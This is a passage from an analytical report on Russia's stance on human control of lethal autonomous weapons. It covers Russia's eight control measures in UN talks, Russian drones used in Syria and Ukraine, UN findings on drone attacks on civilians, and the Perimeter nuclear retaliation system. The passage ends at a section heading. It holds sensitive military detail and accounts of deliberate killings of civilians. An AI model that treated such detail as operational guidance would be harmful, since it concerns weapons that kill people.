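The two explanations lead to somewhat different expectations. If Russia mainly wanted equal status, it should be more willing to accept limits in a forum where it has an equal say. Russia has a veto in the CCW but still opposes binding limits there, which suggests that it wants to keep its military options open. Its hostility to the REAIM declarations is easier to explain by status, because they are not binding and would restrict its weapons very little. Nadibaidze accepts that strategic interests matter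 as well as identity.

She suggests that supporters of regulation should rely less on humanitarian arguments, which Russian officials distrust, and more on the danger that malfunctioning or hacked weapons could set off a crisis between nuclear powers. This argument might appeal to a government that sees itself as a guarantor of global security, but it would probably not be enough unless Russia also came to fear its rivals' autonomous weapons more than it valued its own.

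## What Russia counts as human control

Russia agrees that humans must control autonomous weapons, and in its 2021 paper for the GGE it committed itself to this however "advanced" the weapons become. But it denies that control requires operating the weapon directly, or that other states may decide how much control is enough. Since at least 2024 it has listed eight ways to exercise control, covering the weapon's life from design to disposal.

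### Eight measures from design to disposal

Russia submitted the list to the UN Secretary-General in 2024 and has since repeated it with small changes in wording. The table lists the measures in the order an army would apply them.

| Stage | Measure | What people can influence |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Greater reliability and fault tolerance | How often the weapon fails, and what it does when a part breaks |
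| Testing | Trials in a real operating environment | How well its users know its errors |
| Production | Checks on components and on the finished product | Whether soldiers receive the weapon that the testers approved |
| Training | Only people who have mastered the procedures may operate it | Whether the crew uses it as intended |
| Planning | Limits on types of target | What it may attack |
| Planning | Limits on duration, area and scale | When and where it attacks, and how often |
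| Operation | Timely intervention and deactivation | Whether an attack goes ahead |
| Disposal | Checks on dismantling and disposal | Who can get hold of the weapon or its parts |

The measures depend on one another. A fault-tolerant drone flies home when its camera fails, but a reliable drone can still choose the wrong targets, because software can make the same mistake every time. Testing is supposed to reveal such mistakes, but the results are useful only if the factory then builds the same weapon. Fitting a cheaper heat sensor after the trials could make the test results worthless.

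A munition that completes 300 independent trials without a single wrong strike could still have a true error rate of up to about 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. At that rate, an army that launched a thousand of them might hit ten wrong targets. Russia does not state how many trials are enough or what error rate it would tolerate.

Language probably partly explains why Russia's list of forms of human control includes factory inspections and scrapping. Russian has two words for what English often calls "control". *Upravlenie* means steering or command, while *kontrol'* usually means checking or supervision. The Russian Federation's 2019 paper uses *kontrol'* both for human control of autonomous weapons and for the inspection of prototypes, where the English version has "check". Someone who thinks of control as checking would include factory inspections. But checks on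 a drone's production and disposal don't let anyone influence which vehicle it attacks.

### Whether people must be able to intervene

Russia lists intervention as one of eight options, but has also described it as close to a requirement. In 2019, 2024 and 2025, it wrote that the weapon's control system "should provide for intervention" to change how the weapon operates, up to complete deactivation.

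Under that sentence, intervention could come from a human operator or "the upper-level control system". The latter could be a headquarters staffed by officers, or a computer that manages a group of drones and switches one off when it strays outside its area. The computer might do this faster than any person, and people would have written its rules, but Russia would be counting one machine's ability to stop another towards human control.

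Russia made its strictest demand, "continuous operator monitoring" with an emergency stop at the operator's command, elsewhere in its 2024 and 2025 submissions, among nine measures for reducing risk. Others include protection against unauthorised access, criteria for deciding when a weapon is ready, and prioritising AI that collects and processes information for commanders. Russia says all nine "could" reduce risk, so it does not commit to having an operator watch every weapon.

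Russia's June 2026 paper still lists timely intervention among its "possible methods" of control but omits the sentence about what the control system should provide. Russia also omitted that sentence in 2021 and later restored it, so the omission may mean little. The 2026 paper also covers military AI in general, where a stop command would often make no sense, as in software that schedules repairs.

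Some Russian experts consider the power to stop a weapon essential. Kozyulin (2026), a researcher at the Foreign Ministry's Diplomatic Academy, writes in the April 2026 slides *Military Artificial Intelligence* that control may be indirect and states may choose its forms, but operators must be able to break off a combat mission in an emergency. The same slides list limited radio contact and electronic warfare among the reasons why nobody can ban autonomous weapons, but an emergency stop is also most likely to fail under those conditions.

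### "Forms and methods" left to each state

Russia has insisted since at least 2019 that the "forms and methods" of control are for each state to decide. A government could therefore choose which of the eight measures to use and how strictly to apply them. Russia gives little argument for this position. The closest it comes to one is in June 2026, when it defends similar freedom in weapons reviews on the grounds that states differ in their capabilities and technology.

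There is a good argument for flexibility. A rule requiring operators to watch live video would be unworkable for an underwater drone out of radio contact, and would add little to the safety of a gun that shoots down missiles over open sea. Most supporters of a treaty accept this, and the GGE's draft called for control appropriate to the context.

But that argument supports letting control vary between weapons and situations, while Russia wants it to vary between governments. If a French and a Russian battery launch identical munitions over the same town, the residents face the same danger from both, so it is hard to see why only one battery should need a working abort link. Russia could answer, correctly, that the law of war already takes means into account, because attackers must take "feasible" precautions and a rich army can do more than a poor one. But a court can still ask whether a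 precaution was feasible, whereas nobody outside the country can question its choice of controls if that choice is purely a matter of national discretion.

Russia also claims discretion over how it regulates industry. In June 2026 it called a proposal for international assistance with national regulation, including regulation of private companies, "counterproductive" and warned against "arbitrary international oversight".

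### Why Russia rejects "meaningful human control"

Russia says that meaningful human control has no general relation to law and that the concept only politicises the talks. One reason, according to the PIR Center, is that deciding whether control is meaningful requires a value judgement, which would be "purely arbitrary" and could serve national interests. In 2025 Russia extended the objection to "context-appropriate human control and judgement", which is almost the same phrase as the one in the GGE's rolling text. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* lists a background paper that the Chair wrote on that phrase for the 2025 talks.

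The main treaties on the conduct of war do not contain the phrase "meaningful human control". They also do not contain a general requirement of "human control", which Russia accepts. New treaties often introduce terms that had no legal meaning before, so a term's absence from existing law is not a reason to keep it out of negotiations, though the term should not be presented as already binding.

The complaint about arbitrariness is stronger. Two honest officers could disagree about whether ten seconds with a blurred picture amounts to meaningful control. States could solve this by agreeing on specific rules, for instance that certain weapons need an abort link or may search for no longer than twenty minutes. Russia would presumably reject that as well, because a fixed minimum would take the choice away from governments. So its main objection must be to any common standard, rather than to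 the vagueness of "meaningful."

Russian experts use the term "meaningful human control". Kozyulin heads many of his slides with it, as one of the challenges that military AI creates. In September 2026 Russia joined the consensus on a GGE report that treats human control and judgement as necessary for complying with the law, although it had objected to very similar wording a year earlier. Russia could accept the wording more easily once the report no longer required weapons to be predictable or reliable.

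### The 2022 concept and the national strategy

If each state chooses its own forms of control, Russia's internal rules matter more than the papers it submits in Geneva. The most important known document is a "concept" that the Defence Ministry adopted in 2022 on how the armed forces should develop and use weapons that contain AI. That August the ministry also announced a new department to develop AI weapons, according to C4ISRNET's *Russia military to develop weapons using artificial intelligence* (2022).

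The ministry has not published the concept. UNODA lists a working paper about it that Russia submitted to the GGE in 2023, and the PIR Center cites that paper for Russia's definition of LAWS. Russia's 2025 submission mentions the concept in one sentence, which gives its title and year, in a passage on how Russian forces observe humanitarian law. Gerald Mako, in an analysis for the Lieber Institute, describes it as internal guidelines for human accountability but quotes no rules from it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it requires a Russian commander to keep a link to a weapon, or how long he may let a weapon search for targets.

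Bendett (2023), in *Russian military debates AI development and use*, reports that the ministry adopted a human in the loop as its guiding approach to research and development. This is much stricter than anything on Russia's list, since an operator in the loop approves each attack. Russia may be more cautious in weapons research than in diplomacy. But a guiding approach to research doesn't bind forces in combat, and an army can drop it without telling anyone.

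President Vladimir Putin approved the National Strategy for the Development of Artificial Intelligence, a public document, by decree in October 2019 and revised it in 2024. The 2019 text is mainly about the economy, science and public services. One of its principles forbids using AI to harm citizens deliberately, which could not ordinarily apply to a missile because missiles are built to cause harm. Mako writes that the strategy reinforces the same framework of accountability in military and civilian uses, but this seems to overstate its relevance to weapons.

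The strategy also includes a principle of transparency, which it defines partly as the explainability of how AI works and reaches its results. In Geneva, Russia dismisses explainability as having no general relation to law. A civilian principle need not suit weapons, since there is less time to explain a missile defence launch than a refused bank loan. However, the strategy was issued by presidential decree, which is a legal act in Russia, so explainability evidently has a place in Russian law.

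### One hour without a link

Suppose an artillery captain wants to destroy enemy armour on farmland six kilometres long and four wide. Photographs taken at 13:50 show six armoured vehicles and no civilians. At 14:00 he launches a loitering munition that will search this area for armoured vehicles and destroy itself after an hour. It has passed its 300 trials, and its crew is fully trained. It has no radio link, because the enemy could jam the signal or use it to find the crew.

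At 14:25 an armoured ambulance drives in to collect wounded soldiers. Armies often build such ambulances on the same chassis as their troop carriers. At 14:40 the munition correctly identifies the ambulance as an armoured vehicle but does not detect the red cross on its side, and it kills everyone on board.

Russia's definition of lethal autonomous weapons excludes munitions, so it does not cover this one. But in 2025 Russia applied its list to all "weapons systems and military equipment with AI technologies", which would include the munition. Without this wider category, the list would, by Russia's account, apply to no existing weapons, since Russia told the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe in February 2025 that there were no working models of lethal autonomous weapons.

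The captain had real control at 14:00. He chose the kind of target, the place and the time, and the ambulance crew would be alive if he had done nothing. He probably had more influence over the outcome than an operator who gets two seconds to approve a strike from a grainy picture. Russia is right to count these earlier choices as control, and people who equate control with triggering each strike by hand tend to overlook them. Few people would call artillery uncontrolled, even though a shell can't be aborted after firing either.

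A shell, however, usually lands within a minute or two and does not search for a target. The captain's control weakened as his photographs aged, because more vehicles could have reached the farmland since they were taken. A vehicle moving at 30 kilometres an hour can travel 5 kilometres in ten minutes and 30 kilometres in an hour. If the farmland is treated as a single point and roads are ignored, the area a vehicle could come from grows from about 80 square kilometres to about 2,800. The captain would have to know about 36 times as much ground to be equally sure of what the munition would meet at the end of its flight. A ten-minute time limit is therefore a strong form of control and a day-long limit is a weak one, but Russia's list does not distinguish between them.

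Of the eight measures, the munition clearly lacks only timely intervention. Whether this matters to Russia depends on which of two sentences in its papers is given priority. If the control system *should* allow an operator or a higher system to intervene, the munition fails, because nobody can change its timer if an ambulance appears. If each state *can* choose among the listed forms of control, the other seven are enough. The first reading fits the 2019, 2024 and 2025 papers better, because Russia states the requirement before it turns to national discretion. But a government that preferred the second reading could cite the next sentence, and no other state could prove it wrong.

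Responsibility is clearer, at least at first. The captain assigned the mission and ordered the launch, so under Russia's rule he must answer for the strike. In 2025 Russia added that control is "based on all information available at the moment" of the decision to use force. Many states take a similar view of commanders, and it would be unfair to blame the captain for failing to foresee something nobody could have known.

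In this case the rule could leave nobody to blame. The captain had recent photographs, the crew followed its procedures and the testers found no errors. Russia also holds developers and manufacturers responsible for their decisions, but they would be at fault here only if the engineers knew, or should have known, that the software ignored red crosses. An operator who saw the cross over a video link and let the attack continue would plainly be at fault, but there was no link, so nobody had to make that decision.

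A prosecutor might still argue that the captain should have expected ambulances, since armoured units in combat suffer casualties. He could have set a ten-minute limit or configured the munition to ignore vehicles with a red cross, if its software could recognise one. The engineers could have included ambulances in the trials. Russia's list covers all these measures under its general headings, but it contains no rule that would have required the captain or the engineers to use them.

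### Shared measures without a shared minimum

Most of the list is uncontroversial. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023) notes that the GGE, including Russia, agreed that states must comply with international law throughout a weapon's life cycle. The group also advised states to train operators and, where necessary, to limit targets, duration, area and scale. The rolling text of December 2025 added realistic testing and a way to deactivate the weapon. Only the checks on production and disposal are at all distinctively Russian.

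Russia's wording is stricter than the draft rolling text on one point. The draft would accept a weapon that can destroy or disable itself instead of one that people can deactivate, so the captain's munition would pass because of its timer. Russia's wording refers to someone or something being able to intervene, and if Russia meant this as a requirement, the munition would fail it.

The disagreement is thus more about whether states owe one another any particular amount of control than about the kinds of control. Bode et al. (2023), who compare Chinese, Russian and American practice, argue that without common rules, how states use these weapons will shape the level and quality of human control. For example, if several armies let munitions search for an hour without a link and nobody objects, an hour becomes normal, and perhaps three hours will later become normal too.

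Agreement on general principles does little to prevent this. The main conclusion of the GGE's 2023 session was that states must not use autonomous weapons that are "incapable of being used in compliance" with humanitarian law. The campaign group Article 36 calls this conclusion circular in *UN expert talks on autonomous weapons continue to go round in circles* (2023). Russia's list has a similar weakness, because a government can satisfy it by deciding for itself that its tests were realistic, its limits tight and its intervention timely.

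Defenders of the Russian view can fairly reply that few rules on the conduct of war provide for inspections, and that armies will not reveal how their targeting software works. Russia also offers to exchange information voluntarily, which it described in 2025 as a way to build confidence. At the 2023 talks, it gave the GGE a paper on its new concept, but Article 36 reports that Russia insisted on excluding observer states, international organisations and campaigners from the meeting on its last scheduled day.

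Russia could answer part of the criticism without a treaty or foreign inspections. The Pentagon publishes Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomy in weapons, without disclosing any code. If the 2022 concept states when a weapon needs a link to its operator, or who may approve a launch without one, Russia could publish those paragraphs. Other governments could not verify that Russian officers obey them, but they would know what the officers had been told to do.

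## Russian weapons in Syria and Ukraine

Russian forces have used armed robots and drones in Syria and Ukraine, so one can compare these weapons with the measures on Russia's list, such as reliable design, realistic testing and timely intervention. Operators initially controlled most of the weapons by radio, and the radio link was vulnerable in both wars. Russian engineers have responded either by keeping the operator connected to the drone through a cable or by letting software finish the attack without an operator.

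### The Uran-9 in Syria

The Uran-9 is a ground robot the size of a small tank, armed with a 30 mm cannon and anti-tank missiles. Its crew uses its cameras to steer it and fire its weapons from a distance, so it is remote-controlled, not autonomous. Russia tested it in combat in Syria, and Andrei Anisimov, a senior researcher at a Defence Ministry institute, presented the results at a conference in St Petersburg in April 2018. The American Foreign Policy Council, a Washington think tank, calls his report a "candid admission".

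The crew was supposed to be able to control the robot from about 2,800 metres away, according to the military news site Task & Purpose. Among low-rise buildings, the average range was only 300 to 500 metres. Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank* reports that the crew lost control 17 times for up to a minute and twice for up to an hour and a half. It is unclear what the robot did during these outages.

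The crew also had trouble identifying and hitting targets. The robot's sensors could identify targets no more than 2 kilometres away, and it could fire only while standing still. btvtinfo (2019), a blog about armoured vehicles, reports that the gunners had low-resolution monochrome screens and that the missile launch circuits failed eight times. Even with a perfect link, a gunner could have mistaken a tractor for an armoured vehicle on such a screen.

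The Uran-9 did badly on reliability, one of the measures in Russia's later list. It also did badly on intervention, because operators cannot switch off a robot they have lost contact with. It did well on testing, since the army tried it in a real operating environment, found the faults, and let a researcher describe them in public. But in January 2019 the head of the manufacturer announced that the army had accepted the robot and that the first production batch was nearly finished (Military Periscope, 2019). The engineers may have fixed the worst faults in the nine months after Anisimov's talk. Still, Russia's list includes trials but sets no pass mark, so an army could follow it and buy a weapon that had failed its trials.

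### How to tell whether a drone is autonomous

A Russian official described how the Uran-9 worked. For the drones in Ukraine, outsiders have to rely on less direct evidence.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's claim | What the maker wants buyers to believe | It is advertising |
| Footage | What the drone hit, and sometimes that software was tracking it | It rarely reveals who picked the target, and armies publish their successes |
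| Recovered hardware | What the drone could do, for instance whether it could receive commands | The same computer can navigate, track a target or select one |
| Recovered software | Which objects the drone was meant to recognise | Few people get to examine it |
| Intelligence statement | What a government has concluded | The government may be at war with the drone's owner |

Almost all public evidence about Russian drones comes from Ukraine, which has the wreckage. Ukraine wants stricter export controls, so it has an interest in drawing attention to Western chips in Russian weapons. Its conclusions therefore call for more caution than its identification of the parts, which journalists and manufacturers can check.

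### The KUB and the Lancet

The Russian company ZALA Aero, part of the Kalashnikov group, presented two loitering munitions in 2019. One of them, the KUB, carries about three kilograms of explosive and dives either at coordinates that its crew enters or at a target in its camera image. In the first case, it is closer to a slow artillery shell than to an autonomous weapon. ZALA has advertised software that recognises objects by type in real time. When a KUB crashed in Kyiv in March 2022, photographs of the wreck led to reports that Russia was using AI to choose targets. The photographs showed that Russia was using the KUB, but not that it had switched on the software.

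Russia has used the Lancet much more. By early 2023 it was enough of a threat to feature in the Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Combined Arms Units to Combat Iranian-Made Strike UAVs* (2023), a handbook for ground troops. Typically a reconnaissance drone finds a gun or vehicle, and an operator then flies the Lancet towards it, watches the video and locks on to the target. Software keeps the Lancet pointed at the target during the dive. In 2019 its maker made the much bigger claim that the Lancet could find and hit a target autonomously.

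The Russian military and its supporters have published many videos of Lancet strikes, some with a box drawn around the target. The box is fair evidence that software was tracking the target, but it doesn't show whether the software or the operator chose it. The live video suggests that somebody was watching. On public evidence, the Lancet has a human operator in the loop until the last part of the dive, when the operator may no longer be able to stop it.

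### Shahed-type drones and the V2U

The Shahed is a long-range attack drone of Iranian design that Russia now builds itself and calls Geran. Before launching an ordinary Shahed, the crew enters the coordinates of a fixed target, often hundreds of kilometres away. The drone flies there automatically and attacks that point whatever happens to be there. People therefore choose the target, but they cannot recall the drone or otherwise control the attack after launch.

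Newer versions have more computing power. A Ukrainian military official described one, the MS001, as a "digital predator" that identifies targets by itself, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin*. The MS001 reportedly uses the Jetson Orin, a small computer that the American company Nvidia sells for robots and cameras. Nvidia replied that it sells these modules to students, developers and startups, and not in Russia or for military purposes. It did not address what the MS001 does with the module, so the claim that the drone identifies targets by itself rests on the official's statement.

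The V2U, a smaller strike drone that Russia was using near the Ukrainian city of Sumy in 2025, had the same kind of computer. Hubina's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025) quotes Ukraine's military intelligence as saying the V2U can "autonomously search for and select targets". The drone's parts support some of this claim. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* reports that it has only one satellite navigation module, probably because Ukraine jams the signals, and presumably navigates by comparing its camera image with stored photographs of the terrain.

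Navigating to a town is a different task from selecting a target there. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* finds that the drone's camera and computer would allow computer vision, and notes that many Western drone companies use the same computers. A drone with these parts could therefore be anything from a remote-controlled weapon with a good autopilot to one that selects and attacks targets on its own. The V2U can apparently operate either way. Its operators can take over and fly it by video through a modem with a Ukrainian SIM card, according to United24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia’s AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*. This means human control depends partly on whether the drone has a phone signal.

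### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

The best-documented case of a Russian drone selecting its own target is a strike in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. An explosion near a gas station killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing model. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), an account of a New York Times investigation, Ukrainian experts and officials believe an operator programmed it to fly to the gas station. They believe it was then to choose the exact point of attack itself, using its training to recognise objects such as propane tanks.

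The experts had several kinds of evidence:

- The drones had cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator.
- The drone that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting.
- Investigators found Jetson Orin computers in the drones.
- The computer in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted. The experts found stored images of the terrain, and code that they said revealed which objects it was trained to recognise and attack.

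The missing antennas are strong evidence that nobody was steering, but a drone without an antenna might fly to fixed coordinates, as a Shahed does. The evidence for target selection is the code, as interpreted by the Ukrainian side. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones from the attack, and Nvidia confirmed from the pictures that they were its product, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). This is far better evidence than exists for the V2U, but it would be stronger if an independent laboratory had published the code.

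Some reports, including *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026), call the drone fully autonomous. That is a little too strong, because a person chose the gas station. *How Russia Developed the First Killer AI Drone* (Dubow, 2026) more cautiously calls the strike possibly Russia's first with a drone that relied entirely on its onboard AI to target and detonate. The drone fits the description that the GGE adopted two months later, since it identified, selected and engaged a target without an operator. Russia can still maintain that it has no lethal autonomous weapons, because its own definition excludes munitions, and a drone that blows itself up is arguably a munition.

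It is also doubtful how much the software is to blame for the deaths. The Insider reports that the drone failed to get round a building and exploded before it reached its target. If it had worked as intended, it would have blown up propane tanks at a gas station in a city, which could easily have killed more people. A gas station is normally a civilian object unless the military depends on it. The most important decision in this attack was therefore probably a human's choice of target.

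### The state of deployment in late 2026

According to Meduza, by August 2026 the Russian and Ukrainian armies used machine vision at scale in the last stage of an attack, after an operator had chosen the target. No other use of autonomy was widespread. Drones that choose their own targets were still experimental, and Ukraine told The New York Times that Russia had been testing them in Zaporizhzhia since May. Three days before the gas station strike, *Guided Bomb Attack on Zaporizhzhia Enterprise, 2 Dead, 17 Injured* (Savić, 2026) reported AI-enabled Russian drones in the region.

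The technology was spreading to other weapons. On 12 August Ukrainian military intelligence announced that it had found a Jetson Orin in a new Russian cruise missile, the S-71M Monokhrom. Markings dated the part to March 2025. A cruise missile might use such a computer only to navigate, so this is weaker evidence than the code from the Molniya. In October the Ukrainian outlet DSnews reported that Russia was using AI to recognise targets and plan drones' routes. Later that month *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reported President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's warning that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as early as 2027.

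Ukraine is also adding AI to its weapons. A Ukrainian official told Savage for *Ukraine conflict* that the country was developing drones with AI and an alternative to the Lancet. By October 2026 it was using AI in automated gun turrets, according to its air force. A speaker quoted by Radio Svoboda said AI could spot a target from a kilometre away and put a box round it before the pilot sees it. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov disclosed that Ukraine was testing systems in Russian-occupied Crimea that select targets independently. By late August nobody had reported deaths from those tests, but the Ukrainian systems raise the same questions about control as the Molniya. Gerald Mako, writing for the Lieber Institute, considers Ukraine's use of AI more restrained and generally lawful. This may well be right, though outsiders can investigate little of what happens in occupied territory.

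### Fibre-optic drones

Fibre-optic drones avoid jamming while keeping the pilot in control. The drone unrolls a hair-thin glass cable as it flies, which carries video to the pilot and commands back to the drone. Electronic warfare cannot interrupt these signals. The pilot finds the target, steers the drone into it and can turn away at any moment before impact, unless the cable snags or breaks. Little is automated beyond keeping the drone stable.

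The evidence for this is unusually good because both armies have recovered the drones and their spools, and discarded cable covers the fields near the front. Russian forces were already using these drones in 2024, earlier than the mid-2025 date Mako gives. He reports that the drones first struck the outskirts of Kharkiv in late February 2026.

Mako rightly regards these fibre-optic drones as a model of the "timely intervention and deactivation" that Russia recommends in Geneva. They would also satisfy many campaigners who want a human to approve every attack. Yet he reports that Russian forces use the drones to hunt civilians.

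### The weapons and Russia's list

Three kinds of measure on Russia's list are the easiest for outsiders to check.

| Weapon | Limits set before launch | Intervention after launch | Reliability and testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uran-9 | Less important, as the crew directs it throughout | Yes, except when the link fails | A realistic trial found serious faults |
| KUB | Coordinates, if the crew enters them | Unclear | Little known |
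| Lancet | An area, and usually a particular target | Yes, while the video link lasts | Years of combat use, but no known error rate |
| Ordinary Shahed | One fixed point | No | Jamming can send it off course |
| Shahed MS001 | Unknown | Unknown | Reportedly in field tests |
| V2U | A route; limits on targets are unknown | Yes, within mobile coverage | Little known |
| Molniya with onboard AI | A destination and types of object | No, it has no antenna | It missed, and others in the attack failed to explode |
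| Fibre-optic drone | Less important, as the pilot directs it throughout | Yes, while the cable holds | The pilot can see errors as they happen |

The table includes the ordinary Shahed only for comparison, since Russia's list concerns weapons with AI. Among the others, the Molniya departs most clearly from Russia's stated requirement that the control system allow intervention, because it cannot receive a signal. A Russian diplomat could cite national discretion and add that the operator had limited the drone to one place and certain objects, but the requirement still did not prevent Russia from building a drone whose operator cannot intervene.

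Russia's position on testing is more troubling. Russia recommends trials in a real operating environment, and if Ukraine is right, Russia tested the autonomous Molniya over a city that had about 700,000 residents before the war. Tests are supposed to reveal a weapon's errors before it endangers civilians, but Russia's wording does not require this, and one could even argue that a city at war fits the wording best.

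The list also includes checks on disposal, but several drones landed in Zaporizhzhia largely intact, with readable software. This failed Russia's own standard and is the main reason anyone outside Russia knows how the drones work.

### Civilians killed by short-range drones

Drones that people fly have killed far more civilians than drones known to have chosen their own targets. *2025 deadliest year for civilians in Ukraine since 2022* (UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, 2026) gives verified figures for short-range drones, which armies use near the front line.

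| Civilian casualties from short-range drones | 2024 | 2025 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killed | 226 | 577 | 155% |
| Injured | 1,528 | 3,288 | 115% |
| Total | 1,754 | 3,865 | 120% |

These drones caused almost a quarter of the 2,514 civilian deaths that the mission verified in 2025. The figures cover attacks by both armies, including one in December that killed a woman in Russian-occupied Horlivka. But Russia is responsible for most of the casualties. From February 2022 to April 2025, 89 per cent occurred in Ukrainian-held territory, according to UN News' *Short-range drone attacks deepen crisis on Ukrainian frontlines* (2025).

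The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine reports in *Civilian Casualties Soar in Ukraine in the First Half of 2026* (2026) that short-range drones killed and injured more civilians in June 2026 than in any earlier month of the full-scale war. People who had fled told the monitors that drones had hunted them while they shopped, cycled or walked their dogs.

Many of these attacks were deliberate. The *Report of the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine* (2025) examines drone attacks along more than 300 kilometres of the Dnipro River, where Russian units fly drones across from the occupied bank. It concludes that the attacks amount to war crimes and to the crimes against humanity of murder and forcible transfer of population. The investigators, appointed by the UN Human Rights Council, interviewed 226 people for the report, which also covers deportations, and established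 where 247 videos were filmed.

A woman in the village of Veletenske said that in August 2024 she was parking her car at home when she noticed a drone overhead. She hid in the garage, and the drone dropped an explosive on it, injuring and temporarily deafening her. Two more drones hit her house later that day. In other cases, one drone made a hole in a roof, another dropped an explosive through it, and more drones hovered nearby to keep people from putting out the fire.

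The investigators found no sign of soldiers at or near the places attacked. Every type of drone used had a camera that sent live video to its operator, "leaving no doubt about the knowledge and intent of the perpetrators". Telegram channels belonging to the units or to people close to them published videos of the attacks, some with mocking comments. *Deadly drones* (2025), a bulletin from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), had already called for an end to deliberate attacks on civilians with these drones.

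### Russia's response

Russia denies that its forces target civilians. It does not recognise the Commission and has not answered 35 written requests for access, information and meetings. The Commission also cites a February 2024 interview in Russian media in which drone operators in the Kherson region said they watched the whole area and destroyed whatever could hinder them. This could describe attacks on military supplies, but it does not explain strikes on houses, ambulances and people working in their gardens.

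Russia accuses Ukraine of the same conduct. Russian authorities reported that Ukrainian attacks with all kinds of weapons killed 253 civilians in Russia in 2025 and 250 in the first half of 2026. The UN monitors could not verify the 2025 figure because they have no access to Russia. The Commission tried to investigate alleged Ukrainian drone attacks on civilians in occupied areas but could not finish, partly because Russia did not give it access or answers. Some of the accusations may be true, but Russia has made them hard to confirm, and they would not excuse its own attacks.

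### Human pilots and lawful use

The attacks along the Dnipro show that human control does not ensure lawful use, although the two often come up together in Geneva as if one led to the other. The pilots had live video and time to look, and could turn away until the last seconds. They met a stricter standard of control than anything on Russia's list, and used that control to follow people home. Most supporters of a treaty consider human control necessary but not sufficient, so the attacks do not contradict their view. The attacks are stronger evidence against the position of Russia, which expects existing law and responsible commanders to prevent them.

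The UN counts all short-range drones together, with or without AI, so its casualty figures provide very little evidence about the effects of autonomy. The rise in 2025 could be due to more drones, orders to attack civilians or better guidance. The figures cannot show whether drones that chose their own targets would have killed more or fewer civilians.

What an autonomous drone attacked would depend largely on what people programmed it to attack. A drone limited to armoured vehicles would not have attacked the woman in Veletenske unless it misidentified her car as one. If its commanders had wanted to empty the village, they could have programmed it to attack any car or any house with a warm roof. The UN Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine's *Russian authorities committed crimes against humanity through attacks on Ukraine’s energy infrastructure* (2026) finds that Russia deliberately attacked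 civilian objects. Shahed-type drones have been among the main weapons in its attacks on the power grid, and human planners choose where ordinary Shaheds are sent.

Human control is still useful in such cases because it makes crimes easier to prove. The Commission could infer intent because a pilot had watched his victim on a screen, and it identified several drone units and their commanders. An autonomous drone that transmits nothing creates no such record. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia had comparable evidence only because the Molniya's computer was unencrypted, and its makers could easily encrypt it.

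## Human control of nuclear launch and Russia's automated retaliation system

The Geneva talks concern conventional weapons, but Russia's best-known automated system, Perimeter, is nuclear. Also called "Dead Hand", it was built by the Soviet Union to ensure retaliation even if a nuclear strike kills the country's leaders. The best evidence suggests that a few people, with very little information, still have to act, although popular accounts often describe Perimeter as a machine that could start a nuclear war by itself.

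### Warning, decision and transmission

A nuclear launch has three stages, and engineers can automate each one separately. First, satellites and radars detect signs of an attack, and a person or computer assesses whether it is real. Then someone decides whether to launch. Finally, the order travels to the missiles.

Missile warning systems have been partly automatic for decades. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Sunlight on high clouds had caused the error. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, suspected a false alarm and waited for confirmation, which never came, instead of reporting an attack to his superiors. He had no power to launch missiles, but if he had reported an attack, Soviet leaders would have had only minutes to decide how to respond.

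Automatic transmission of launch orders is less controversial. Russia's president, defence minister and chief of the General Staff each have a "nuclear briefcase", the Cheget, which sends their authorisation to the General Staff. Machines can carry the coded order from there to the missiles without weakening human control, as long as they cannot create an order themselves.

Artificial intelligence could be used at any of the three stages. RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, warns that engineers have little data for training AI to recognise a nuclear attack, so a system that does well in simulations may struggle in a real crisis. People may also trust the system too readily (automation bias), especially under pressure, because its output can look more objective than a colleague's opinion. A president who personally decides to launch could therefore be acting on a machine's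 mistake.

### How Perimeter works

Much of what outsiders know about Perimeter comes from Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on it. He later described it in a book of his own and in interviews with the American journalist David Hoffman. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, had brought the system to wide public attention in 1993. Russia has never published a full description, so the following sequence may be out of date:

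1. In a crisis, the leadership switches the system on by sending a preliminary authorisation through the General Staff. In peacetime it lies dormant.
2. Sensors look for nuclear explosions on the country's territory by measuring ground tremors, light, radioactivity and air pressure.
3. The system checks its links to the General Staff. If they work, somebody with authority is presumably alive, and the decision stays with that person.
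4. If the leaders have given the authorisation, the sensors report explosions and the links are dead, the decision falls to a small duty crew in a deep bunker.
5. The crew launches command rockets, which carry radio transmitters instead of warheads.
6. The rockets broadcast the launch order to the surviving nuclear missiles as they fly over the country.

The Soviet military tested the last step of Perimeter, its automated retaliation system, in November 1984, when a signal from a command rocket launched an intercontinental missile from Baikonur in Kazakhstan. Perimeter entered service two months later.

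The United States also had command rockets until 1991, but they would have broadcast a recorded message to crews, who still had to launch their weapons themselves. The Soviet rockets could launch missiles directly, as the test showed, so Perimeter automated transmission much more thoroughly.

Neither country needed automation to be able to retaliate after an attack destroyed its government. British prime ministers leave handwritten letters in the safes of missile submarines, telling the captain what to do in that situation. The captain has to determine whether Britain has been destroyed, much as Perimeter's crew has to determine whether Moscow has.

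### Whether Perimeter was ever fully automatic

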